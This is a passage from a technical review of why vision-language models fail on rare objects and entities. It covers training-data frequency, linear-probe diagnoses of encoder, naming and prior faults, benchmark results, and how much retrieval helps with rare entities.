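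| Head | 74.6 | 76.2 | 78.6 |
| All | 69.3 | 69.5 | 70.2 |

The full procedure raised accuracy by 2.2 points on the rarest 5% and by 4.0 points on the head, so the gap between the two groups grew from 6.7 to 8.5 points.

It isn't clear which questions belong to the head. Its label in the paper suggests the most common 80%, but 74.6% accuracy on those questions and 68.5% on the other 20% would give an overall score of 73.4%, not the reported 69.3%. The head is probably much smaller. Accuracy didn't fall steadily with rarity, since the original model scored 70.0% on the rarest 10% and 67.9% on both the rarest 5% and the rarest 15%. Differences of a point or two between such small groups may be due to chance.

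Frequency also matters when the task is only to name an object. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, found a strong correlation between how often an ImageNet class occurred in the training data of vision-language models and the models' accuracy on that class.

The scoring may exaggerate the effect, however. An answer had to contain the exact class name, so "dog" would count as wrong for a picture of a rare breed. Answering a VQA question about the animal's colour or position would not require knowing the breed, so accuracy on such questions may depend less on how common the breed is.

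### Word frequency when the training data is closed

*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* compared the Google Books word frequencies mentioned earlier with the accuracy of two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL. The models classified short videos of people into 11 emotions, with 45 videos per emotion so that no emotion dominated the score.

The models did better on emotions with more common names. The correlation between English word frequency and F1 score was 0.79 for Gemini and 0.80 for Qwen. With Chinese word frequency, it was 0.63 and 0.75. All four correlations were statistically significant, but each is based on only 11 emotions, so a few emotions can have a large effect on the result.

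Other results in the same study make the cause less certain. The study trained two specialised classifiers, which use no text from the web, on videos in which some emotions are much more common than others. One scored 0.70 on happiness and 0.18 on contempt, and the other scored 0.69 on happiness and 0.04 on helplessness. Book frequencies cannot have affected these models directly. Either the rare emotions had too few training videos, or contempt and helplessness are harder to recognise in a face than happiness. Both explanations could also apply to Gemini and Qwen.

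### Does rarity itself cause the errors?

One objection to all these studies is that word counts are a poor guide to what a model has seen, because captions leave out the obvious. Kamath and colleagues point out that "green banana" is a more likely phrase than "yellow banana", although most bananas in pictures are yellow, so PMI calculated from captions would make yellow bananas look unusual. Kamath and colleagues add that models can usually handle colours that captions omit, because they can learn what yellow looks like from other objects.

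Random counting errors of this kind tend to weaken a correlation, so they cannot easily explain why one appears. Udandarao and colleagues found the same log-linear trend whether they counted only in captions or only in images. Still, some errors may be systematic, because people mention objects that stand out, and those are probably also easier for a model to recognise. Caption counts could then predict accuracy partly because they measure how prominent an object usually is. Qu and Xie acknowledge that they did not check their caption counts against human labels of the images.

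A second objection is that rare things may be harder to recognize for reasons other than their rarity. Rare classes include many species that differ only in small details, and rare emotions may be subtle. PMI values from LAION-400M predicted the accuracy of LLaVA with OpenAI's encoder about as well as they did for the encoder trained on LAION-400M. This could be because web datasets contain similar pairs, as Qu and Xie infer, or because low-PMI questions are harder for every model. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between the concept frequencies of different datasets, which supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

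Changing the training data is the best way to answer both this objection and the general one that correlation does not show cause. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, removed a few everyday concepts, including easily recognised ones such as pizza, umbrellas and toothbrushes, from the images and text used to train LLaVA-1.5-7B. They also replaced the usual CLIP encoder, which had been trained on captions, with one trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. The new encoder could recognise all the removed concepts, and the language model had already learned the words for them.

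They then showed the model about 100 pictures of each concept, asked what was in the image, and checked whether the answer named the concept. The model trained without the concepts named them in 21.5% of cases, and the same model trained on the full data named them in 87.3%. For a much smaller captioning model, the figures were 1.2% and 84.0%. The missing examples caused most of these failures, since both versions of each model were tested on the same concepts and pictures.

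The experiment compares training on zero examples of an object with training on the usual number, so it shows that examples matter but not how accuracy changes between 10 examples and 10,000. Some of the failures were also failures to use the expected word. For one picture of a pizza, the model described a large round pie with a crust, which would be enough to answer many questions about the picture.

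Showing a model rare concepts more often during pretraining can make it more accurate on them. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that does this for CLIP on LAION-400M. For the evaluation, the 1,000 ImageNet classes were sorted by frequency into 25 groups of 40. CLIP trained with this method on half as many samples as the standard version was more accurate on the rare classes and almost as accurate on the common ones. It was also more accurate at every frequency than a version trained on a random half of the data. The method changes which images CLIP is trained on as well as how often each concept appears, so frequency may not account for the whole gain.

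## Where in the model the failure arises

When Gideoni and colleagues removed concepts such as pizza from LLaVA's training data, the model usually failed to name them, although its vision encoder could recognise them. When objects are merely rare in the training data, the failure can arise in the vision encoder, the connector or the language model.

Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, give the example of a street scene in which LLaVA took a bollard for a traffic light. Such an error could come from any of these faults:

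- Encoder fault: the vision encoder produces nearly the same features for bollards and traffic lights, so the rest of the model cannot tell them apart.
- Naming fault: the features differ, but the model has not learned to connect those of a bollard with the word "bollard".
- Prior fault: the features are good and the model can name bollards, but its language prior favours "traffic light" in a street scene and outweighs what the picture shows.

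The wrong answer is the same in all three cases, so it cannot reveal the cause. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) used GPT-4o to sort wrong answers by type. Of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on VQA v2 that fell into the three main categories, GPT-4o attributed 27.8% to "object blindness" and 20.4% to "prior bias". But GPT-4o received only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, without the picture or the model's features, so it could judge only whether an answer sounded like a guess.

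### Experiments that separate the faults

Researchers usually locate the failure with a linear probe. They leave the model unchanged, record its features for a set of labelled pictures, and train a simple classifier to predict the labels from those features. If the classifier can tell bollards from traffic lights in new pictures, the features contain the necessary information, and the error arises later in the model.

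A good probe result makes an encoder fault unlikely, but a second experiment has to separate the other two:

| Fault | Linear probe on the encoder's features | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Low accuracy | A better encoder improves the answers, with the same language model |
| Naming | High accuracy | Training on named pictures improves the answers, with the same encoder |
| Prior | High accuracy | The model keeps giving the usual answer when the picture changes or is missing |

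A probe is trained on labelled examples of exactly the classes in the test, and the vision-language model may never have had such examples. High probe accuracy therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the model had any chance to learn the objects' names. Low accuracy may only mean that the probe, a simple classifier, cannot extract information that a larger network could use.

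The faults can also combine. If the features do not clearly distinguish a bollard from a traffic light, even a mild prior can decide the answer. The GQA-OOD oracle received the right words as input, so its results could not separate encoder faults from naming faults.

### Good features behind poor answers

In their 2024 study of image classification, Zhang and colleagues asked why vision-language models name objects less accurately than the encoders inside them. LLaVA-1.5-7B uses a CLIP encoder, so they could compare the two on the same ImageNet pictures:

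| System | Trained on labelled ImageNet pictures | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, choosing among the 1,000 class names | No | 74.8 |
| LLaVA, writing a name freely | No | 22.8 |
| LLaVA, choosing the most probable class name | No | 35.3 |
| The same, adjusted for each name's probability without the picture | No | 47.6 |
| Linear probe on CLIP's features | Yes | 85.2 |
| Linear probe on LLaVA's last layer | Yes | 77.1 |
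| LLaVA after further training of its connector only | Yes | 85.7 |

The probe on LLaVA's last layer scores only 8 points below the probe on CLIP's features, so most of the information survives through the language model. However, the probes were trained on labelled examples, so the fairest comparison for LLaVA's answers is the 74.8% that CLIP scores without labelled examples. LLaVA's best score is 27 points lower than that, and an encoder fault cannot explain the difference because both models use the same encoder.

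The adjustment in the fourth row raised accuracy by 12 points, which suggests that a language prior explains some of the loss. It compares each class name's probability with and without the picture, which can discount names that the model favours regardless of the picture. In the last row, training only the connector on named pictures brought LLaVA's accuracy level with that of the probe on CLIP's features. This points to a naming fault, since neither the encoder nor the language model had to change.

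The naming fault was worst for rare classes. LLaVA scored 82.7% on classes that occurred more than 10,000 times in its training data and 3.0% on those that occurred fewer than 10 times. Its accuracy correlated strongly with these counts, but the correlation disappeared after training on ImageNet. The accuracy of CLIP, its encoder, showed no correlation with the same counts, so classes that were rare in LLaVA's training data were not especially hard for the encoder. The encoder could still be at fault for things that are rare on the web as a whole, since Udandarao and colleagues found that some concepts are rare in CLIP's training data too.

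The new training examples can be captions that mention the object's name in passing, such as "A guinea pig playing in the grass", instead of classification exercises. When Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA on such captions, its accuracy on a test of 102 kinds of flower rose from 5.9% to 92.0%. Training on plain labels raised it to 97.6%.

Another way to locate the fault is to give the model the object's name. ImageWikiQA, a test from the same study, has 2,000 multiple-choice questions about ImageNet objects, such as where the animal in the picture comes from. GPT-4 scored 61.2% from the pictures and 100% when it received the name instead. The 100% was guaranteed because the researchers kept only questions that GPT-4 could answer with the name and not without it. LLaVA scored just 55.9% even with the name, so most of its errors would remain if it recognised every object, because it lacks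 the facts.

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss in tasks that need no rare names, such as judging depth or finding the same point in two pictures. The models often performed no better than chance, although their encoders' features were good enough for the tasks. Probes of the visual features at every layer were about as accurate as probes of the vision encoder alone. Adjusting the prompt helped only a little, and the models' choices resembled those of blind baselines.

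Fu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret visual features, but training the connector was enough in the ImageNet experiment. The different tasks may explain this. To name a guinea pig, the language model needs only an input that resembles a word from its training data, which a connector can provide. Matching points across two pictures requires it to compare features in a way it may never have learned from text. Fu and colleagues' tasks do not involve rare objects, so their results show that a model can fail to use good features for reasons other than rarity.

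### Features and answers in FG-BMK

In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared features and answers much more broadly. Their benchmark, FG-BMK, has 1.01 million questions about 280,000 images from 13 existing datasets of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft, food and other things. One part has true-or-false, multiple-choice and short-answer questions. The other tests the visual features directly, using linear probes and searches for similar images.

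The wrong options in the multiple-choice questions come from the same parent category as the right one, so the questions become harder as the categories become narrower. InternVL3 scored 99.76% at telling classes of animal apart, such as birds from insects. Its score fell to 90.75% for genera and 61.18% for bird species within a genus.

Four of the datasets allow a comparison between answers and features. These are the results for Qwen3-VL:

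| Dataset | Categories | Multiple choice (%) | True or false (%) | Linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTARSI (aircraft seen from above) | 27 | 71.34 | 62.87 | 96.03 |
| SkinCon (skin conditions) | 48 | 66.51 | 67.70 | 72.48 |
| FGVC Aircraft (ordinary photographs) | 100 | 92.29 | 81.43 | 55.65 |
| Stanford Dogs | 120 | 96.28 | 92.48 | 77.29 |

The probe is nearly 25 points more accurate than the multiple-choice answers on aircraft seen from above, but 37 points less accurate on ordinary photographs of aircraft. Yu and colleagues infer that the model is weak at understanding in specialised fields, such as aerial images, and at visual discrimination in common ones.

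The scores don't support the second half of that inference, because a probe on FGVC Aircraft chooses among 100 types, while a multiple-choice question offers only some types from one parent category. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of preferring any given wrong type to the right one, and that these chances are independent. It would be right 97% of the time (0.99³) with 3 wrong options but only 37% of the time (0.99⁹⁹) with 99, even though its ability to tell types apart is the same.

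Zhang and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet by varying the number of options. LLaVA was 46 points less accurate than CLIP with 100 class names to choose from, but only 6 points less accurate with two. The language model gets information about the aircraft in the image only through the visual features, so features that support 92% accuracy on multiple-choice questions must contain a good deal of information about the aircraft's type.

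For MTARSI, the mismatch strengthens the conclusion, because the probe had to choose among all 27 types, at least as many options as the questions offered, and still did much better. The true-or-false score of 62.87% is especially weak, because guessing would give about 50%. Yu and colleagues' other three models show the same pattern on MTARSI, with probe scores of 89% to 95% and multiple-choice scores of 60% to 70%.

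A naming fault is therefore the most likely explanation for the errors on aerial images, but the probe had the advantage of labelled examples. MTARSI has about 340 pictures per type, compared with about 67 in FGVC Aircraft. Yu and colleagues blame the errors on the scarcity of such specialised concepts in pretraining data, though they did not count them. They found that training on specialised pictures substantially improved the answers, as we would expect if the fault is in naming.

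Another comparison in the study gives better evidence that the encoder is at fault on ordinary aircraft. When every system had to choose among the same 100 types, a linear probe on a vision-language model's features reached at most 78.88%, while a network designed for such fine distinctions reached 95.40%. The photographs therefore contain differences that the probes could not find in the general-purpose features. Vision-language models that were trained on the dataset and wrote short answers scored even lower, at 66.19%, so more information was probably lost after the encoder.

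Some information also disappears in the connector. Yu and colleagues trained probes on LLaVA's visual features before and after the connector. On bird species, accuracy fell from 79.77% to 73.17%, and the average drop over five datasets was 3.39 points. One reason may be that the captions used to train the connector are too general, such as "bird" for an albatross. When the researchers retrained the connector with specific names, accuracy on birds rose to 75.06%.

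### Why some bird species were harder than others

Yu and colleagues then asked LLaVA true-or-false questions about birds, half with the right species name and half with a wrong one. Accuracy was close to 90% for some species and about 30% for others. A score well below 50% suggests that the model had connected some species with the wrong names, but chance explains part of the spread because each species has only a few dozen pictures.

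To find out why LLaVA's accuracy varied between species, Yu and colleagues first trained it further on the same number of pictures and questions for each one. It became consistently accurate on all of them. If some species were too hard to recognise, its accuracy on those should have stayed low. They then searched LLaVA's original training data and found the species almost absent. Differences in how often each species appeared there could hardly explain such uneven accuracy, so they concluded that LLaVA had largely inherited the unevenness from its language model.

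The first step, that the features can support accurate answers for every species, is convincing. The second does not account for the vision encoder's own pretraining on hundreds of millions of web captions. Some species must have appeared there far more often than others, so their features may have been better from the start. Balanced training with enough examples could make up for weak features as well as for missing names. Pairing the same encoder with a different language model would help distinguish the two explanations. If accuracy stayed low for the same species, the encoder would be the more likely source.

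The result also fits the ImageNet experiment, where the frequency of a class in LLaVA's training data strongly predicted accuracy. Frequency can only predict accuracy if it varies. When nearly all the species are absent from that data, any differences in accuracy between them must come from what the encoder and the language model learned before that training.

Teaching a model new names can damage its other abilities. When Yu and colleagues trained an InternVL model on fine distinctions after its general training, its score on questions about charts fell from 27.36% to 13.45%. Mixing the two kinds of data from the start kept the chart score at 26.79%, and the model was about as accurate on the fine distinctions as when it learned them afterward.

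*Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) gives the encoder a larger role than the bird experiment does. The study replaced parts of the model one at a time. A better language model raised scores on all kinds of test about equally, while a better vision encoder helped most with fine distinctions between categories. Pretraining also improved performance on these distinctions, particularly when the language model's weights could change during that stage. The encoder thus limits how many similar things a model can tell apart, and joint training determines how much of that ability the model uses in its answers.

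An accurate answer doesn't prove that the model's visual features are good. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues disabled parts of the attention mechanism in three models with CLIP encoders. CLIP's features usually contained meaning that the language model could use directly, but when the features were weaker, the language model could partly compensate.

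### Does the model look at the rare object?

Hu and colleagues propose, more specifically, that models fail on rare objects because the objects' visual features are weak and the language model gives them too little attention. Attention here is the weight the model gives to each part of the picture as it writes a word. In the street scene, the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B gave little weight to the area around the bollard.

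Their remedy leaves LLaVA unchanged. They first build a vector for each object class from cropped pictures and from descriptions and synonyms that a language model supplies. A small added network, the adapter, uses these vectors to adjust the image features before they reach LLaVA's language model. The system also compares the picture with the class vectors and adds the three best-matching class names to the prompt as hints.

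The method was tested on CODA-LM, a set of driving scenes with objects such as strollers and debris. A typical question asks for a description of the object inside a red rectangle. A GPT model scores each answer from 1 to 100 by how close its meaning is to the reference answer, so the scores are not percentages of correct answers. The less frequent categories are barriers, vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists, and "other" objects.

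| Category | Frequency in CODA-LM | LLaVA-1.5-7B | With adapter and hints | Change | Unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Lower | 39.3 | 68.3 | +29.0 | 70.9 |
| Other | Lower | 40.2 | 68.3 | +28.1 | 62.5 |
| Vulnerable road users | Lower | 40.5 | 56.1 | +15.6 | 54.6 |
| Cone | Higher | 54.5 | 84.9 | +30.4 | 84.9 |
| Vehicle | Higher | 48.9 | 73.0 | +24.1 | 66.5 |
| Light | Higher | 54.4 | 61.4 | +7.0 | 48.8 |
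| Sign | Higher | 48.8 | 48.2 | −0.6 | 52.1 |
| All | | 46.5 | 72.8 | +26.3 | 67.9 |

On this test, the method raised LLaVA's overall score and narrowed its gap between more and less frequent categories from about 12 points to about 3, in a simple average over categories. Most of the gain came from the adapter, which reached 70.2 overall without the hints, compared with 55.8 for the hints alone.

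It is less certain that the adapter works by repairing attention to rare objects. Scores for common cones rose as much as scores for rare barriers, which means that much of the improvement had nothing to do with rarity. The adapter had trained on 10,727 questions and answers from the same dataset, which would help it with driving scenes in general. It may also have learned how the reference answers are worded, and answers more similar to them score higher.

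On satellite images, Hu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data. LLaVA scored 20.9 without changes, 33.2 with the adapter and hints, and 34.7 after ordinary fine-tuning. With only 190 test questions, the last two scores are practically equal. Training examples from the right domain were enough for the gain, without any special treatment of rare classes. Of the two rarest categories, the score for sports facilities rose from 15.5 to 34.5, but the score for construction fell from 12.2 to 10.0.

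On CODA-LM, two existing training-free methods, one of which steers the model's attention, raised LLaVA's score only from 46.5 to 46.7 and 47.0. If the model could identify a bollard and failed only because it attended to the wrong place, steering its attention should have helped more, unless the steering was poor. Attention to the object did increase after the adapter was added, but that may be a result of recognising the object rather than the cause.

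The results for unmodified Qwen2.5-VL also cast doubt on rarity as the main obstacle. The model scored 70.9 on barriers and 52.1 on signs, and its average was about the same for the less and more frequent categories. Objects that are rare in CODA-LM may have been common in Qwen2.5-VL's much larger training data. Signs may be difficult for another reason, such as small writing.

Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that models often hold reliable visual evidence internally but make too little use of it. They used the attention in a model's deeper layers to find the relevant regions, then highlighted those regions by masking the rest of the picture. This improved accuracy in the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families without any training. The models' attention was already on the right regions, so the remaining fault lay in how they used the evidence.

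### When expectation outweighs the picture

Researchers detect a fault in how a model uses its priors by giving it text that conflicts with the picture. Yu and colleagues added misleading remarks to questions about birds, such as "seems to be a black-footed albatross". Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 71.49% to 28.69%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Their strongest blurring of the pictures lowered it only to 65.55%.

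The question format made a large difference. On multiple-choice questions, the remark lowered accuracy from 74.04% to 63.01%, about as much as the strongest blur, which lowered it to 64.29%. The remark also comes from the user, and a model may go along with it for reasons unrelated to what is common in its training data. The experiment shows that text can outweigh visual evidence, at least when the model is unsure of the species, but a language prior affects answers without such a remark.

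*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tests for remembered answers more directly, by altering well-known optical illusions. In one familiar type, two lines of equal length look unequal. If one line is made longer, the correct answer changes, but a model that has only memorised the illusion will still call them equal. The paper reports that many models kept their answer after such changes. It lists both language priors and low image resolution as possible causes. A model that cannot detect a small change would also keep its answer.

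Larger contradictions are easier to see. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContraSense, a benchmark of 4,698 items with pictures that defy common sense, such as a black banana, a burning ice cube or a cat taller than the buildings around it. GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions and questions, an image generator drew the pictures, and five people removed or corrected faulty items. A matching set of ordinary pictures provides a comparison.

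Each picture comes with six questions about such things as the objects, their colours and their number, and every question has five options. The main score, Contra-Acc, uses the worst of the six results for each picture:

| Model | Ordinary pictures (%) | Pictures that defy common sense (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86.08 | 60.03 | 26.05 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.95 | 54.02 | 37.93 |
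| GPT-4o | 85.44 | 52.11 | 33.33 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 79.18 | 36.91 | 42.27 |

People scored 96.04% on the strange pictures, so the pictures were clear enough for people to answer the questions. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Taking the worst of six results exaggerates the differences in accuracy on single questions. If a model's errors were independent, GPT-4.1's scores would correspond to about 97.5% per question on the ordinary pictures and 92% on the strange ones, a difference of 5 or 6 points. But the errors are concentrated in certain questions. Lin and colleagues selected the questions whose answers contradict expectation, and on these GPT-4.1 got 45.01% right overall and 35.00% on colours, where guessing would give 20%.

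They also replaced the pictures with random noise. The models still answered the common-sense question in the ordinary set correctly about 95% of the time, so that question hardly tests vision. The models did much worse on the corresponding question in the strange set. The ordinary scores in the table are therefore partly the result of guessing from expectations, which widens the gap between the two sets.

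The low scores on strange pictures have more than one possible cause. A model that calls a black banana yellow is plausibly relying on its prior about bananas, but Lin and colleagues do not report how many of the wrong answers were the usual answers for the object. Some errors came from the order of the options. GPT-4.1 chose the last option only about 63% as often as it would have without a position preference. The encoder may also contribute, since CLIP on its own is less accurate on pairs of things with a low PMI. Testing a linear colour probe on the encoder's features for the strange pictures would show whether those features already represent a black banana as yellow.

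## Naming rare things and recalling facts about them

Some questions require a model to identify the exact species, building, product or dish in a picture. Researchers call these entities. *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of Dominus Flevit Church with the question "Which year was this building constructed?" The model must recognise the church and then recall that it dates from 1955.

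A test that scores only the year cannot show which step went wrong. Suppose two models each answer 100 such questions. Model A recognises 40 of the buildings and gives the correct year for 36 of them. Model B recognises 90 but gives the correct year for only 36. Both score 36%, although model A mainly needs better recognition and model B needs more facts. A model can also answer some questions correctly without recognising the building, for example by working out which continent a church is on from its style and surroundings.

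### Recognition or recall?

Researchers can separate the two steps by giving the model the entity's name instead of the picture, as in the ImageWikiQA test described earlier.

Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, used ViQuAE, which pairs trivia questions with pictures, to separate failures of recognition from failures of recall. They tested four recent models that reason in writing before they answer: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. A language model read the wrong answers and the reasoning behind them, and judged that in 76.3% of them the model had mistaken the entity for a different one. When given the entity's name, the models answered 84.9% of these questions correctly. By this estimate, failed recognition alone explains about 65% of all the errors (0.763 × 0.849).

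Recall matters more in other tests. *SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pairs a question such as "In what year was the person in the image born?" with a simpler one, "Who is the person in the image?" The table shows the results for 569 questions that require both identifying the subject and recalling a fact about it.

| Model | Full question (%) | Recognition question (%) | Full question, with the recognition answer supplied (%) |
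|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.24 | 56.94 | 61.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.67 | 59.58 | 64.15 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 55.36 | 55.71 | 69.95 |

The models got 30% to 38% of the questions wrong even when they were told what the entity was. GPT-4o failed 43% of the recognition questions, but giving it those answers raised its score by only 5 points, probably because it also lacked many of the facts about the entities it could not recognise.

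*Encyclopedic VQA* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2023) contains questions about details such as who founded a monastery or how long a species lives. PaLM, a language model that cannot process images, answered 19.7% of the questions correctly from the text alone, 31.0% when also given the entity's name, and 78.4% when given the entity's Wikipedia article. Recalling facts was therefore a larger obstacle for PaLM than not knowing the entity's name. On ViQuAE, most errors were in recognition, which may be because trivia questions tend to be about better-known facts. The newer models tested on ViQuAE may also know more.

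A model can recognise an entity and know a fact about it but fail to connect the two. In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) collected 15,395 pictures of popular people, landmarks, paintings and logos in a dataset called PopVQA. For each model, they kept only the entities it could name, then asked for the same facts given either the name or the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of questions correctly when given the name and 27.6% when given the picture. For Qwen2-VL, a newer model, the figures were 47.6% and 43.3%.

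Cohen and colleagues replaced LLaVA's internal features for one picture with those for another partway through its processing. Swaps made up to about layer 20 of 32 changed the name the model gave. They infer that LLaVA identifies the entity so late that few layers remain for looking up the fact. When the question asked for someone's spouse, a common mistake was to name the person in the picture.

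A model that writes down the object's name before answering turns a question about a picture into a text question, which should avoid much of this loss. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) points out that writing a description first doesn't help if the description leaves out the relevant object.

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) uses similar comparisons to label individual errors. It labels an error "unknown entity" if the model cannot reliably name the entity, and "visual-evidence failure" if the model can name it but no longer identifies it once the picture is degraded. The label is "unrecallable fact" if the model recognises the entity but answers correctly only when the question states the name. The study also pairs every question with a blank white image to remove questions that a model can answer from the text.

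Some recognition failures are failures of recall. Min and colleagues studied entities that a model named correctly in some attempts but not in others, so it had evidently stored the names. They inserted a sentence into failed attempts, just before the first wrong name. A distinctive clue, such as the keys that traditionally identify Saint Peter, raised accuracy by 13.3 points, while a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1. The clues came from a model that had the answer, and the researchers kept only those from which another model could name the entity without the picture. A model would therefore be expected to gain less than 13.3 points by examining the picture more closely on its own. Training two small models to mention such clues improved their recognition by about 2 points.

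### Tests of entity knowledge and popularity

The main tests differ in whether and how they measure an entity's popularity:

| Test | Questions | Measure of popularity |
|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek (2023) | 1.35 million generated, 8,900 written by people | Average monthly Wikipedia page views |
| Encyclopedic-VQA (2023) | 221,000, most with several pictures | None |
| SnapNTell (2024) | 75,680 about 7,568 entities | Wikipedia page views over 60 days |
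| SimpleVQA (2025) | 2,025 | None |
| CRAG-MM (2025) | 6,462 single questions, 1,956 conversations | Public traffic figures, in three levels |
| WorldVQA (2026) | 3,500 | Frequency rank of the name in web data |

PaLI-X scored 10.8% on InfoSeek's human-written questions, compared with 86.1% on VQA v2. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 52.8% on SimpleVQA, the highest of the 18 models Cheng and colleagues tested. *VisualSimpleQA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly answered a little over 60% of its factual questions but only a little over 30% of a harder subset.

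*Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) gives accuracy by popularity on ViQuAE questions for its own system, SKIP, and an earlier one, RA-CM3. Both systems look up information while answering.

| Monthly page views of the entity | SKIP (%) | RA-CM3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 74.3 | 71.1 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 65.8 | 63.4 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 54.2 | 52.7 |
| Fewer than 100 | 41.2 | 40.3 |

The gap between the most and least popular entities is 33.1 points for SKIP and 30.8 for RA-CM3. Even the scores on rare entities may overstate how well the systems recognise them, because many ViQuAE questions can be answered without the picture. Chen and colleagues found that PaLM answered 31.5% of ViQuAE questions from the text alone, including "Who betrayed him for 30 pieces of silver?"

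*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing recognition alone. A typical question is "What bird is in the picture?", with the answer "Chestnut Shortwing". The name must be specific, so "dog" is wrong for a Bichon Frise. Gemini 3 Pro named 47.4% of the entities correctly, Kimi K2.5 46.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 36.8% and GPT-5.2 28.0%. All four now have successors, which may do better. In the tests by Min and colleagues, the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 20.5%.

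These scores are low partly because of how the questions were chosen. Zhou and colleagues ran five leading models on the candidate questions, dropped the questions that all five answered correctly, and kept only some of the other easy ones. Questions that none of the five answered correctly make up 28% of the final set, so none of these models could score above 72% if it gave the same answers again.

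Zhou and colleagues then checked how common each entity's name was in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP. Harder questions tended to be about entities with rarer names. They conclude that the difficulty comes from rarity rather than unclear pictures, and people did review the hardest questions. But, as in the earlier studies of concept frequency, the rare things may also be harder to tell apart.

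Page views are a limited measure too, because an entity can be popular but poorly documented, or the reverse. *Think Before You Link* (Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig, 2026) compared 15 measures on a related task, entity linking. A model receives a picture and a passage in one of five Asian languages, and must give the title of the English Wikipedia article about a marked phrase. Cultural Pangea, previously the best model, scored 81.1% overall, but about 43% on the 5% of entities with the fewest page views and about 44% on the 5% with the fewest statements in Wikidata, a database of facts.

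Models score similarly on the rarest entities under each measure of rarity, but the entities themselves are largely different. On average, the rarest 5% by one measure shared only 37% of their entities with the rarest 5% by another. A test that defines rarity by page views alone would therefore miss many entities that are just as hard for models.

### How retrieval works and how much it helps

A model that doesn't know a fact can look it up. This is called retrieval, and the system in Qiu, Madotto and colleagues' *SnapNTell* (2024) shows the usual steps:

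1. An object detector finds the part of the picture that the question is about and crops it.
2. CLIP converts the crop into features, and the system searches an index of captioned Wikipedia images for the closest matches.
3. The captions of those matches identify the entity.
4. The system looks up the entity in a database of facts and on the web.
5. A language model receives the resulting text along with the picture and the question, and writes the answer.

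Qiu and colleagues tested their system with and without retrieval on entities at three levels of popularity:

| Entities | Without retrieval (%) | With retrieval (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 24.4 | 27.1 | 2.7 |
| Middle | 19.1 | 22.7 | 3.6 |
| Least popular | 6.8 | 12.6 | 5.8 |

Retrieval helped most with the least popular entities. Qiu and colleagues report a relative gain of 85.3% for these entities, from a starting score of 6.8%. The system with retrieval still got seven out of eight questions about them wrong, and the gap between the most and least popular entities shrank only from 17.6 to 14.5 points.

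Newer models can search repeatedly. Pengpun and colleagues let Qwen3-VL models read search results, reason about them, and search again up to 20 times. The best version scored 87.9% on the full entity-linking test but only 63.9% on the 5% of entities with Wikipedia articles in the fewest languages. Cultural Pangea scored 47.6% on those rare entities. Reasoning without retrieval did not significantly improve accuracy on them.

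### When the search finds the wrong entity

Retrieval depends on identifying the entity, so it can fail at the same step as the model it is meant to help. Mensink and colleagues measured the effect by using Google Lens, an image search service, to find the Wikipedia article and then having PaLM select a section of it. The system found the right section for 45.6% of the questions. PaLM answered 82.3% of those correctly, but only 20.7% of the rest. Together they give the overall score:

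0.456 × 82.3% + 0.544 × 20.7% = 48.8%

When given the wrong section, PaLM was about as accurate as when given only the question (19.7%). The wrong text did little harm on average because PaLM, without the picture, already got few answers right.

Adding search results can do more harm to a model that already answers many questions correctly. When Pengpun and colleagues added the top five search results to Cultural Pangea's input, its accuracy fell from 81.1% to 74.5%. With keyword search, the version of Qwen3-VL-8B without extended reasoning fell from 83.5% to 78.6%, while the reasoning version rose from 84.2% to 85.8%. Searching by meaning instead raised the reasoning version to 87.9% but left the other version slightly below its accuracy without search. The reasoning version was evidently better at using the results. Retrieval failures accounted for 72% of the best system's remaining errors.

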